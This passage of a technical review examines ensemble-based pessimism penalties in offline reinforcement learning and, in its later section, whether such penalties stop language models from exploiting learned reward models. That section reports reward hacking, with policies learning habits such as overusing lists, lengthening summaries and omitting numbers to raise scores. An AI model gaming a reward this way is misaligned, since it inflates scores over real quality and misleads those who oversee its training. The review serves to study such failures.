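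The table shows the share of ten training runs in which each algorithm found the long path.

| Chance of a guard | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 80% |

A risk-neutral agent took the short path in every run, so the maze results suggest that WCSAC failed to reach the goal because it explored too little, not because of risk aversion as such. Even so, the researchers had to add a small bonus reward along the long path because agents in early experiments did not explore it enough.

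In more complex tasks, the gains were modest. When a simulated robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, ORAC's reward was 32.8 and WCSAC's was 32.1 at the stricter risk level, a difference smaller than the variation in either result. In a building-energy task, ORAC raised the average reward from −1,418 to −1,299, and its cost was slightly higher but still within the limit.

ORAC aims for a safe policy after training but does not guarantee safety while the agent learns. Its optimistic cost estimates can lead the agent towards actions whose danger is still unknown. In a simulator, the agent can learn from the resulting mistakes with little harm, but a physical robot might need limits like RACER's to survive them.

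## Does disagreement between critics track their error, and how large should the penalty be?

A lower confidence bound is safe only if β times the spread is at least as large as the critics' overestimate for every action the policy might choose. Disagreement reveals only errors that differ between critics, and training steers the policy towards actions whose value all the critics overestimate. Designers can reduce this problem by making the critics more diverse, but they still have to choose β, and theory gives no usable value for neural networks. Most researchers find it by trial and error, often in a live environment that someone with only a dataset could not use.

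### What the spread has to cover

The bound m − βσ is at or below the true value whenever

m − true value ≤ β × σ

An ensemble is calibrated if its spread matches the typical size of its errors. An ensemble that is calibrated on average can still overestimate the actions the agent chooses, because the agent picks the action with the highest lower bound. Suppose that, across many random actions, the errors divided by the spread follow a standard normal distribution. At β = 1.64, the bound is too high for 5% of actions. Now let the agent choose among 100 actions with the same true value, the same spread and independent errors. The chosen action's bound is too high if any of the 100 bounds is, which has probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. On average, the chosen action's estimate is 2.51 spreads too high, so its bound is about 0.9 spreads above the true value.

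Experiments usually test something weaker than calibration. An and colleagues measured larger penalties for random actions, which shows that the critics' estimates spread further apart away from the data, but the spread may not grow as fast as the error.

Proofs of a lower bound have to assume that the ensemble covers the truth. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, train an ensemble of models of the environment and give the most weight to those that predict the lowest values. Their guarantee depends on the true environment being one of these models. If it is missing with probability δ, the estimate may exceed the true return by an amount that grows with δ/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and δ = 1%, this amount can reach about 19,600, although no return can exceed 100. A neural network is unlikely to match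 a complicated environment exactly, though Lin and colleagues consider the condition easy to meet with good data and a large pool of models.

### Three lucky pulls

Suppose a dataset contains three pulls of the coin arm from the earlier example, which gives a reward of 0 or 20 with equal probability and so has a true value of 10. With probability 1/8, all three rewards are 20. Every critic that stores the average reward in a table then estimates the arm's value as 20, even if each is trained on its own random resample of the data, because every resample consists of three 20s. The spread of the estimates is 0, so the lower confidence bound is 20 for any β, twice the true value.

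If only two of the pulls paid 20, the average is 13.3, and a large ensemble trained on resamples has a spread of about 5.4. At β = 1 the bound is 7.9, which is below 10. The penalty is therefore large enough after moderate luck, but it vanishes when every pull pays 20, which is when the overestimate is largest.

With more arms, extreme luck becomes likely. If the dataset contains three pulls of each of 20 such arms, the chance that at least one paid 20 every time is 93%. No arm can have a higher bound than 20, so the agent picks one of the lucky arms, expects 20 and receives 10 on average.

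A penalty based on the number of records avoids this because it doesn't depend on the payoffs. Chi and colleagues add a minimum penalty to their variance-based one for the same purpose. With neural networks, there is no obvious way to count similar records, so some designers instead add a different random function to each critic. For the coin arm, a simple version gives each critic one imaginary payoff, either 0 or 20, alongside the three real ones. The estimates are then 15 or 20, with a mean of 17.5 and a spread of 2.5. This restores some of the penalty, but the bound falls to 10 only at β = 3.

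### Critics that extrapolate alike

Critics can also share an error because they generalise in the same way. Suppose each critic predicts value as a straight-line function of a car's speed, and the data give a value of 10 at speed 1 and 14 at speed 2. Only one line passes through both points, so every critic predicts 18 at speed 3. If the car leaves the road at that speed and the true value is 0, every critic is wrong by 18 but the spread between them is zero.

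Neural networks are more flexible, so their predictions usually spread apart beyond the data, but the size of this spread may depend little on the task. In the theorem by Ghasemipour and colleagues on infinitely wide networks, the formula for the spread does not include the rewards, because all the critics generalise in the same way. For a fixed policy, replacing every reward in the dataset would leave the spread unchanged. The spread therefore cannot indicate whether the true values change smoothly or drop sharply beyond the data.

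This helps explain why the MSG algorithm needed its extra term on narrow datasets. If a dataset contains only expert behaviour, the critics have no examples of bad actions from which to learn that such actions have lower values.

Training the policy makes errors shared by the critics more harmful. Each update moves the policy towards actions whose value estimates have a higher mean and a smaller spread across the critics. An action missing from the recorded data that all the critics overrate by the same amount has both, so the penalised updates favour it for the same reason they favour a good action.

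### Forcing the critics apart

An and colleagues studied why their many-critic version of SAC sometimes needed hundreds of critics, and traced the problem to actions just outside the data. Training makes the critics nearly agree about a recorded action. Close to that action, each critic behaves roughly like a sloping plane, so their disagreement depends on how much their slopes differ. If the policy moves a distance k in some direction, then

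variance of estimates ≈ k² × (variance of the critics' slopes in that direction)

Suppose an action consists of a hip torque and a knee torque. Two critics' estimates both rise by 0.8 per unit of hip torque, but per unit of knee torque one rises by 0.6 and the other falls by 0.6. Changing the knee torque by one unit creates a spread of 0.6, and the penalty on that spread discourages the change. Changing the hip torque creates no spread, so the policy can keep increasing it without a penalty, even if the rise in the estimates is an error.

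An and colleagues prove that when the critics' slopes all point in similar directions, the variance must be small in at least one direction. Suppose there are ten critics and three motors, each slope has length 1, and the least similar pair of slopes has a cosine similarity of 0.9 (1 would mean the same direction). Then the spread at distance k is at most 0.17k in at least one direction.

EDAC (Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic) adds a term to the critics' training that penalises cosine similarity between the critics' slopes at recorded actions. This increases the total variance of the slopes over all directions, which is equivalent to shrinking the average slope. The most direct approach would be to increase the variance in the direction where it is smallest, but that takes a lot of computation.

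This substitute can leave directions in which all the critics have the same slope. The slopes of N critics can differ in at most N − 1 independent directions, so for a robotic hand with 24 joints, 24 or fewer critics always leave at least one such direction near a recorded action. But if the average slope is close to zero, the critics predict almost no gain in that direction, so training does little to move the policy that way. When the true value does have a slope, the term pushes the critics away from the true slope, so its weight has to be tuned as well.

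On datasets for the hopping robot, the original method needed 200 to 500 critics, while EDAC needed fewer than 50. Their average scores over 18 locomotion datasets were almost the same, at 84.5 for the original method and 85.2 for EDAC. EDAC matched the larger ensemble with a smaller implied β (about 2.2 for 50 critics, compared with 3.0 for 500), which suggests that the added term increased the spread of the critics' estimates where it had been too small. On one of the hopping datasets, EDAC also cut the time for 1,000 updates from 44 to 31 seconds and memory use from 5.1 to 1.8 gigabytes.

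### When the model is right and the values are wrong

A penalty can also measure the wrong kind of disagreement. Many offline methods train an ensemble of models of the environment, use them to simulate short sequences from recorded states, and penalise steps on which the models disagree. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty can be zero while the critic's values are badly wrong.

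Suppose an agent moves along a line, one position per step. The dataset contains positions 0, 1 and 2, and each imagined sequence lasts three steps. The agent can reach position 5 only by starting at 2 and moving right three times, so position 5 occurs only at the end of a sequence, and no imagined step starts there. Training uses the critic's value for position 5 in the targets for other positions but never corrects it. Sims and colleagues call such a state edge-of-reach.

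If all rewards are zero and the critic happens to value position 5 at 100, then with γ = 0.9 the target for moving right is 90 at position 4, 81 at position 3 and 72.9 at position 2. The agent learns to head for position 5. Because a network generalises, raising the value of position 4 may also raise that of position 5, which raises the targets again. A perfect model of the environment does not help, because it correctly predicts that the agent will reach position 5, and the error is in the critic's value for that position.

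To test this, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned models with the true environment and changed nothing else. Every penalty based on model uncertainty then becomes zero, so all methods that use such penalties reduce to the same algorithm. The table compares MOBILE, a leading method that uses a model-based penalty, with Sims and colleagues' own method, RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning), which drops the model penalty and takes the minimum over an ensemble of critics. Each score is an average over three datasets.

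| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

Sims and colleagues describe the result as complete failure. This is accurate for the walking robot and for two of the three hopping datasets, but performance on HalfCheetah fell only slightly. RAVL worked with both kinds of model.

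The size of the critics' values supports the explanation. Without any penalty, value estimates for the walking robot grew exponentially. Errors in the learned model could have caused this only if the imagined rewards were around 100 million, but they stayed below 10. In a simple two-dimensional task with perfect dynamics, performance first improved, then collapsed as the policy began to aim for edge-of-reach states. Correcting the values only at those states, which made up 0.4% of the states the agent sampled, solved the problem. The explanation also fits the severe overestimation that Ni and colleagues found when they shortened NEUBAY's imagined sequences.

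Disagreement between critics tracks error well here because a critic's value for a state it has never trained on depends largely on its random starting weights, which differ between critics. In the two-dimensional task, the critics disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere. After three lucky pulls, by contrast, every critic has trained on the same misleading data, so they all make the same error.

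Sims and colleagues also found that the older penalties on model uncertainty were correlated with disagreement between critics, probably because both rise with distance from the data. They conclude that these penalties had worked largely by accident. A better model would then have made the methods worse, because it would have removed the penalty but not the edge-of-reach states. This conclusion may hold only on these benchmarks, where learned models are already very accurate. In a task that is hard to model, an agent may need penalties on both model uncertainty and critic disagreement.

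RAVL also restricts the policy less than EDAC does. EDAC's critics train on recorded actions, so they disagree about any action that differs much from those. RAVL's critics train on imagined steps in which the current policy chooses the actions, so they disagree mainly about states at the edge. This may be why RAVL scored 78.7 on medium-quality HalfCheetah data and EDAC scored 65.9.

### β is a tuning constant

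If the true value were normally distributed around the ensemble's mean, with the spread as its standard deviation, β = 1.64 would give a lower bound that holds 95% of the time. Ghasemipour and colleagues used 4 and 8. Under the same assumption, the true value would fall below the bound about once in 31,600 cases at β = 4 and less than once in a quadrillion at β = 8.

A penalty of β = 4 looks less extreme without the assumption that errors are normally distributed. For a distribution of any shape, the chance of a value more than β standard deviations below the mean is at most 1/(1 + β²), which is 5.9% at β = 4. This bound applies only if the critics' spread is the standard deviation of their error. The researchers chose β by its effect on scores. With 64 critics, scores were highest at β = 8 in both large ant mazes and at β = 4 in the smaller ones, possibly because errors that the critics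 share add up over longer paths without increasing the spread.

Buckman and colleagues treated the multiplier similarly when they moved from theory to neural networks. They combined all the constants from their proofs into one number and set it to 0.25 after a brief manual search on a single arcade game. Other methods leave β implicit. In *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Nguyen, Luu and colleagues take the minimum over the outputs of one network and control pessimism only by changing the number of outputs.

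A level of pessimism can be a real probability if the agent assigns probabilities to models of its environment, which an ensemble of critics does not do. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), a 95% pessimistic agent ranks its models from most to least probable and keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to at least 95%. It then maximises its expected reward under the worst of the models it kept. If three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.37 and 0.03, the agent keeps the first two and ignores a disaster that only the third predicts.

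Values of β from different papers are also hard to compare. Cetin and Celiktutan (2023), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, multiply β by the average gap between pairs of critics, which for normally distributed estimates is 1.128 standard deviations. Their best fixed values were 0.86 for a simulated human body, 0.53 for the four-legged robot and 0.34 for the walking robot. In standard deviations, these are about 0.97, 0.60 and 0.38, roughly a tenth of MSG's multipliers. Much of the difference probably comes from their critics sharing a penalised target, which makes the penalty accumulate over many steps.

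### Setting β from returns or from measured bias

The best β can also change as an agent learns. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) found in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the benefit of optimism varied between environments and during training. Their method, TOP, uses a bandit to choose β, favouring values that improved on the previous episode's return.

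TOP optimises returns, which are what the user cares about, and it needs no assumption about the critics' errors. But it gets only one noisy measurement per episode. If returns rise because of something the agent learned 20 episodes earlier, TOP attributes the rise to the current β. It also cannot run on a fixed dataset, which provides no new episodes.

Cetin and Celiktutan set β from the critics' bias instead. Their method, Generalized Pessimism Learning (GPL), compares two numbers for each stored step:

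- the training target, which uses the penalised value of the action that the current policy would take next
- the critic's current estimate for the stored state and action

Stored actions come from older policies and were not chosen to exploit the current critics' errors, so GPL treats the critics' estimates for these actions as correct on average. If the targets are higher than the estimates on average, GPL treats the targets as too optimistic and raises β, and if they are lower, it reduces β. For example, if the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the penalised next value is 12, the target is 11.8. If the critic's current estimate is 11, the difference of 0.8 pushes β up.

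Critic training already computes these differences, so the rule adds very little computation. However, it can miss errors that bootstrapping passes from the targets into the estimates. If both are 5 too high, their difference is zero and β does not change. Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that their assumption may fail with neural networks, but found that in practice GPL kept the bias much closer to zero than fixed penalties did.

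GPL is designed to make value estimates correct on average rather than to give a lower bound, so a well-tuned GPL agent may still overestimate some actions and underestimate others. This suits an agent that can correct its mistakes by acting, but it provides no safety margin for one that cannot.

In experiments on three robots, GPL did better than any single fixed β the researchers tried on all three. Fixed values chosen separately for each robot came close for the walking robot and the humanoid, but the researchers had found those values by averaging the final β of GPL's best runs. GPL still needed some tuning. It changed β slowly, seldom settled when it started far from a good value, and did best with a different starting value for each robot.

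Cetin and Celiktutan also put TOP's rule into their agent, with a choice between a penalty and no penalty. It matched GPL on the humanoid robot, where it soon chose the penalty every time, but did much worse on the other two robots, which needed a moderate penalty. On three tasks with camera images, GPL averaged 635, TOP's rule 583, and the original agent with a fixed penalty 545. GPL's developers ran this comparison, and a longer list of options might have helped TOP's rule. But the rule gets feedback only once per episode, so a longer list would also take longer to search.

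### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's errors on held-out data to set a threshold, and guarantees a minimum probability that a new error will fall within it. Suppose we measure the predictor's error on 99 held-out examples. If the next example comes from the same source, its error has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of these, whatever the distribution of errors. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) applies this method to offline reinforcement learning.

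UNIQ holds out 20% of the dataset and, for each held-out step, computes the mismatch between the value of the current state and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It divides the ensemble's spread by a threshold q, the 90th percentile of these mismatches, and uses the scaled spread to set the level of caution in each state. UNIQ builds on IQL, which learns the value of a state from recorded actions only and has a setting for how closely that value should follow the best of them. UNIQ lowers this setting where the scaled spread is large.

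The guarantee covers the mismatch on recorded steps, which can be zero even when the values are badly wrong. Suppose state A leads to state B with no reward, both are truly worth 0, and the dataset has no steps from B. If the critics value B at 100 and A at 90, then with γ = 0.9 the mismatch is zero. The guarantee also requires new steps to resemble the recorded ones, but a policy that improves on the data will visit different states.

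The threshold is also a single number for the whole dataset, so dividing by it rescales every spread by the same factor. This makes spreads comparable between tasks with different units of reward, but it cannot correct an ensemble whose spread is too small in some states and too large in others. After three lucky pulls, the scaled spread would still be zero. Upadhyay says that the threshold is a scale factor and does not provide a guarantee for each state.

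UNIQ also subtracts β times the unscaled spread when it computes its targets. The conformal step does not set this β, so Upadhyay chooses either 0 or 0.5 for each dataset. The following table shows why one value would not work for all of them. Each score comes from a single training run. "Medium" data come from a moderately skilled policy, and "replay" data come from all stages of that policy's training.

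| β | HalfCheetah, medium | Hopper, medium | Hopper, replay | Walker, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 |
| 0.5 | 45.4 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 |
| 1 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 |
| 2 | 44.5 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 |

Raising β from 0 to 1 improved the score by 9.5 points on one hopping dataset and reduced it by 44.4 points on another from the same robot.

The evidence that calibration helped is weak. The paper reports that removing the conformal step reduced the score on the replay dataset from 59.3 to 16.1, but that version used β = 1 and the full method used β = 0. The full method scored 13.7 at β = 1, so the drop came from β. A version with only one critic at each setting, and so no spread, averaged 59.1 on the four datasets, compared with 59.4 for the full method. Upadhyay attributes the small difference to the choice of datasets. On all nine datasets, UNIQ averaged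 85.2 and IQL 81.6, but the gain may come partly from choosing settings for each dataset. EDAC averaged 92.9 but used about ten times as much memory as UNIQ.

### Tuning without a live environment

Many offline results, including those of MSG and NEUBAY, depend on settings that researchers chose by testing policies in the simulator. A hospital or factory that uses offline learning because trials are dangerous cannot test policies this way. Sims and colleagues call tuning "particularly impractical" in this situation.

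This can inflate the scores substantially. Suppose eight settings are equally good and random variation between training runs gives each average score a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the eight averages can be expected to be about 7 points above the true score.

The larger risk is that the user picks a poor value and cannot tell. The critics cannot reliably rank policies trained with different penalties, because they produced the errors that the penalty is supposed to cover. They will score a policy highly if it exploits an overestimate they share. Held-out records show what earlier policies earned, which may be a poor guide to the performance of a policy that acts differently. For a new dataset, Ghasemipour and colleagues recommend starting with a β of 4, 8 or more and then checking whether less pessimism gives better policies, but that check also requires a way to measure a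 policy's performance.

A fairer test is to tune β on a few tasks and freeze it for the rest. Buckman and colleagues did this with their multiplier of 0.25, which they tuned on one game and used on all four. Lin and colleagues also kept their settings fixed across benchmarks. Scores from such tests are closer to what a user with a new dataset could expect, if the new task resembles the tuning tasks. The results for the hopping robot suggest that even two datasets from the same robot may not be similar enough.

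## Does the penalty stop language models from exploiting a learned reward?

The penalty only partly stops language models from exploiting a learned reward. Developers often train a language model to raise the score that a second network, the reward model, gives to its answers. Averaging the scores of several reward models leaves fewer errors for the language model to exploit, and subtracting a penalty proportional to their spread sometimes helps a little more. Neither method corrects an error that all the reward models share. Most of the evidence comes from small models. When an automatic check supplies the reward, there is no learned score for the penalty to correct.

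### A whole answer as one action

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score answers so that the scores predict which one people prefer. The difference between two scores is usually converted into a probability, so that an answer scoring 1 point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being preferred. The language model is the policy. If a whole answer is treated as a single action, the episode ends after one step and needs no bootstrapped target. The score is then a one-step value estimate, and a penalty on it cannot build up over time.

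The reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so nothing corrects the score of an overrated answer. After a while the scores keep rising but the quality of the answers falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking. To limit this, developers usually maximise

average score − τ × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new and original probabilities. The best policy under this formula multiplies every answer's original probability by exp(score/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Overrating an answer by 1 point therefore makes it 2.7 times too likely, relative to other answers, at τ = 1, but about 22,000 times too likely at τ = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz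 and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the resulting loss of true reward. The loss depends exponentially on the reward model's error divided by τ.

Best-of-n sampling works without training the policy. It generates n answers from the language model and returns the one the reward model scores highest, so a larger n makes it more likely that the returned answer came first because of an error in the reward model.

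### Several reward models instead of one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways to combine reward models: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. They then trained five small reward models on the same labels with different random seeds. In the main tests, each had 44 million parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion.

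With best-of-n sampling and n up to 12,500, the ensembles improved the final score over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. All three rules produced gains about this large, but with noisy labels the plain mean eventually overoptimised and the other two did not.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Using the ensemble's minimum estimate or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation, but stopped it only in combination with a small KL penalty (τ = 0.01). A single reward model needed τ = 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. The variance across the ensemble helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. Without the penalty, the policy had moved towards answers that only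 some of the reward models scored too highly.

Theory offers little help in choosing λ. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show that all three rules are limits or approximations of exponential utility. If the utility's risk aversion is tied to the KL weight τ and the scores are normally distributed, λ should be 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.01 this gives 50, whereas Coste and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that risk aversion and the KL weight need not be tied, and they ran no experiments.

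With a λ this large, disagreement between the reward models can also push the penalised score far below the lowest individual score, as with the earlier gamble that scored below its worst payoff. The variance is hard to estimate. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error of the estimate at about 71% with five reward models and normally distributed scores.

### Errors that the reward models share

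Coste and colleagues' reward models all started from the same pretrained network. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether that matters. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. Fine-tuning each model five times per task gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant and writing factually accurate news summaries.

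Preference data determine only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so one reward model might score two answers 1 and 2 while another scores them 12 and 11. The minimum would then always be the first model's score, merely because its scores are lower overall. To correct this, the researchers added a training term that keeps the average score of each pair of answers close to zero.

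The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data but differed much more on the answers that optimisation selected. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Reward models from the same pretraining run gave those choices 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Varying only the fine-tuning seed in an ensemble therefore reveals less than half as much of the excess score as varying the pretraining run.

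The next table shows how often the chosen summary beat one from the original policy, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble had five members. With a single reward model, the win rate was 85.3%.

| What varied between members | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| Pretraining seed | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |

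Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed, but the penalty generally did not improve on the mean in either case. The exception was with the smallest reward models, where the penalty scored 73.1% and the mean 72.1% for ensembles with different pretraining seeds. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging. The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data and might share some errors, so the researchers also used a separate language model as a judge. Ensembles did better under this judge too, but its ratings showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

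The penalty did not prevent overoptimisation there either. With the smallest reward models and different pretraining seeds, lowering τ from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced the quality score of the penalised policy's summaries from −0.25 to −0.96.

Eisenstein and colleagues also identified specific habits that the policy had learned in order to exploit the reward. Lists made up about 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data, but about 50% of the policy's answers after training against an ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. News summaries trained for accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, so they contained fewer details that could be wrong. The ensembles in this analysis used the plain mean, but a penalty would probably have done little, because the individual reward models gave high scores to the same habits.

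Adding more reward models of the same kind would not solve this. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when a policy is trained on the average of n independently trained reward models, its true reward approaches a limit at a rate of 1/√n. If the models' errors are zero on average, the limit is the reward of a policy trained on the true preferences. Otherwise, it is the true reward of a policy trained on a reward that includes the models' shared bias. As with critics, this bias does not affect the spread of the estimates.

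Ensembles that need less compute may have the same weakness. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one reward model with three output heads performed about as well as three separate reward models. But the experiment used a single 1.3-billion-parameter base model, so it does not show whether multiple heads can replace reward models from different pretraining runs.

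### Penalising changes instead of scores

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, use the spread to decide how far each answer's probability may move. Their policy trains on

score − β × σ × log(new probability / original probability)

The penalty deducts βσ from the score of an answer that has become 2.7 times as likely, the same deduction as in a lower confidence bound, but nothing if the answer's probability has not changed, however much the reward models disagree about it. It is meant to keep the policy near its original behaviour where the scores are unreliable.

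Their theorem compares two policies that maximise the estimated reward. One can move equally far from the original policy in every direction, while the other, the variance-aware policy, has less room to change the probabilities of answers whose rewards are uncertain. If the errors in the estimated reward are normally distributed and independent between answers, the variance-aware policy is no more likely than the other to have a true reward at or below the original policy's. The comparison shrinks the variance-aware policy's limits to fit inside the other's. The independence assumption also excludes errors that affect many answers at once, such as a general preference for lists.

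The experiment trained ten output heads on about 50,000 preference pairs, using one frozen network with 2 billion parameters. The policy was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which continued the openings of film reviews by at most ten tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers trained 40 policies with each method, adjusted β so that the policies from both methods moved equally far from the original model, and scored the results with an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

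| Policy | Average reward | Variance between policies |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Variance-aware | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| Ordinary training | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The variance-aware policies were more consistent, but their average improvement was 80% smaller than with ordinary training. These figures don't clearly support the guarantee. If the rewards were normally distributed, about 39% of the variance-aware policies would fall below the original average of 0.19, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. The method would help only with the worst results, raising the 5th percentile from about −0.06 to about 0.04.

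### Staying close to a reference model

Conservatism can also mean keeping a policy close to a reference model, without a variance penalty. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that more conservatism of this kind led to more reward hacking later. They first trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, on fixed preference data using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. They varied the coefficient that controls how strongly DPO keeps the policy near the reference. They then trained each resulting policy online on school mathematics problems, using the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward, and separately tracked the share of correct answers.

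The measure of hacking adds up, over training, the amounts by which the reward score exceeds the accuracy after each is divided by its starting value.

| DPO coefficient | Hacking measure | Average spread of the reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The reward models disagreed more about the answers of the more conservative policies, even though those answers were slightly closer to the reward models' training data. Disagreement therefore does not simply measure distance from the data. Online training never subtracted this disagreement from the reward, so the experiment provides no evidence that a variance penalty causes or prevents reward hacking.

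The main finding is also weak. Three unrelated values would appear in rising order one time in six, so the reported statistical significance is not credible. The same coefficient also scaled the penalty for moving away from the starting policy during online training, so the offline phase may not have caused the difference. Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training narrows the range of answers, but the three policies had almost the same measured randomness, and the proof in their appendix implies that randomness should increase with the coefficient.

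The hacking measure may be flawed. For the least conservative policy, the difference between the two ratios fell as low as −3 million. This would happen if the policy's first measured accuracy was zero, because the formula would then divide later accuracies by about 0.0000001. Every later measurement with a correct answer would give a huge negative difference, which counts as zero hacking, and that alone could make this policy look the safest.

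### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Since the reward models in an ensemble can all make the same error, some methods estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical answers. The prediction tends to be worse on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its squared error from the reward model's score. They tested this with best-of-n sampling from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at n = 512.

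| Selection rule | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score only | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Score minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

With the reward score alone, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% as the number of samples grew. The penalty prevented most of this decline. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model altogether worked best, so a penalty with any finite multiplier could have done little more than approximate that result. The small network had been trained only on GSM8K answers.

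Part of the gain may come from formatting. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also didn't give its final result in the required format. A preference for typical answers helps on these tasks because it favours correct formatting, but it might count against an unusual and better answer elsewhere.

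Other recent methods introduce caution in different ways. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model itself to give low scores to answers a policy would exploit, while still fitting the preference data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where members of an ensemble disagree or where human annotators disagree.

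### Automatic checks and larger models

Many language models now also train on tasks with verifiable rewards, where a program runs unit tests on their code or compares their answer with the correct one. These tasks don't need a learned reward model. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a common training method for them, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which has no critic. An ensemble penalty therefore has no learned estimates to compare unless the developer adds a learned model. Incomplete tests can still reward bad code, but running the same tests five times would normally give the same result each time, so the spread and the penalty would both be zero.

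GRPO also uses a standard deviation, but to normalise rewards. It samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. This standard deviation measures how much the answers differ in quality, whereas a lower confidence bound uses the uncertainty about a single answer.

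Direct tests of ensemble penalties have used models far smaller than today's leading ones. The largest reward models had 1.3 billion parameters in Coste and colleagues' experiments and 3 billion in those of Eisenstein and colleagues. *Pessimism's Paradox* trained a 14-billion-parameter policy, but without a variance penalty. Encouragingly, Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped when the reward models were nearly as large as the policy. But the most effective ensembles needed separate pretraining runs, and five of those would be extremely expensive for a very large model. Fine-tuning five copies of one model costs much less, but those copies share more of their errors.
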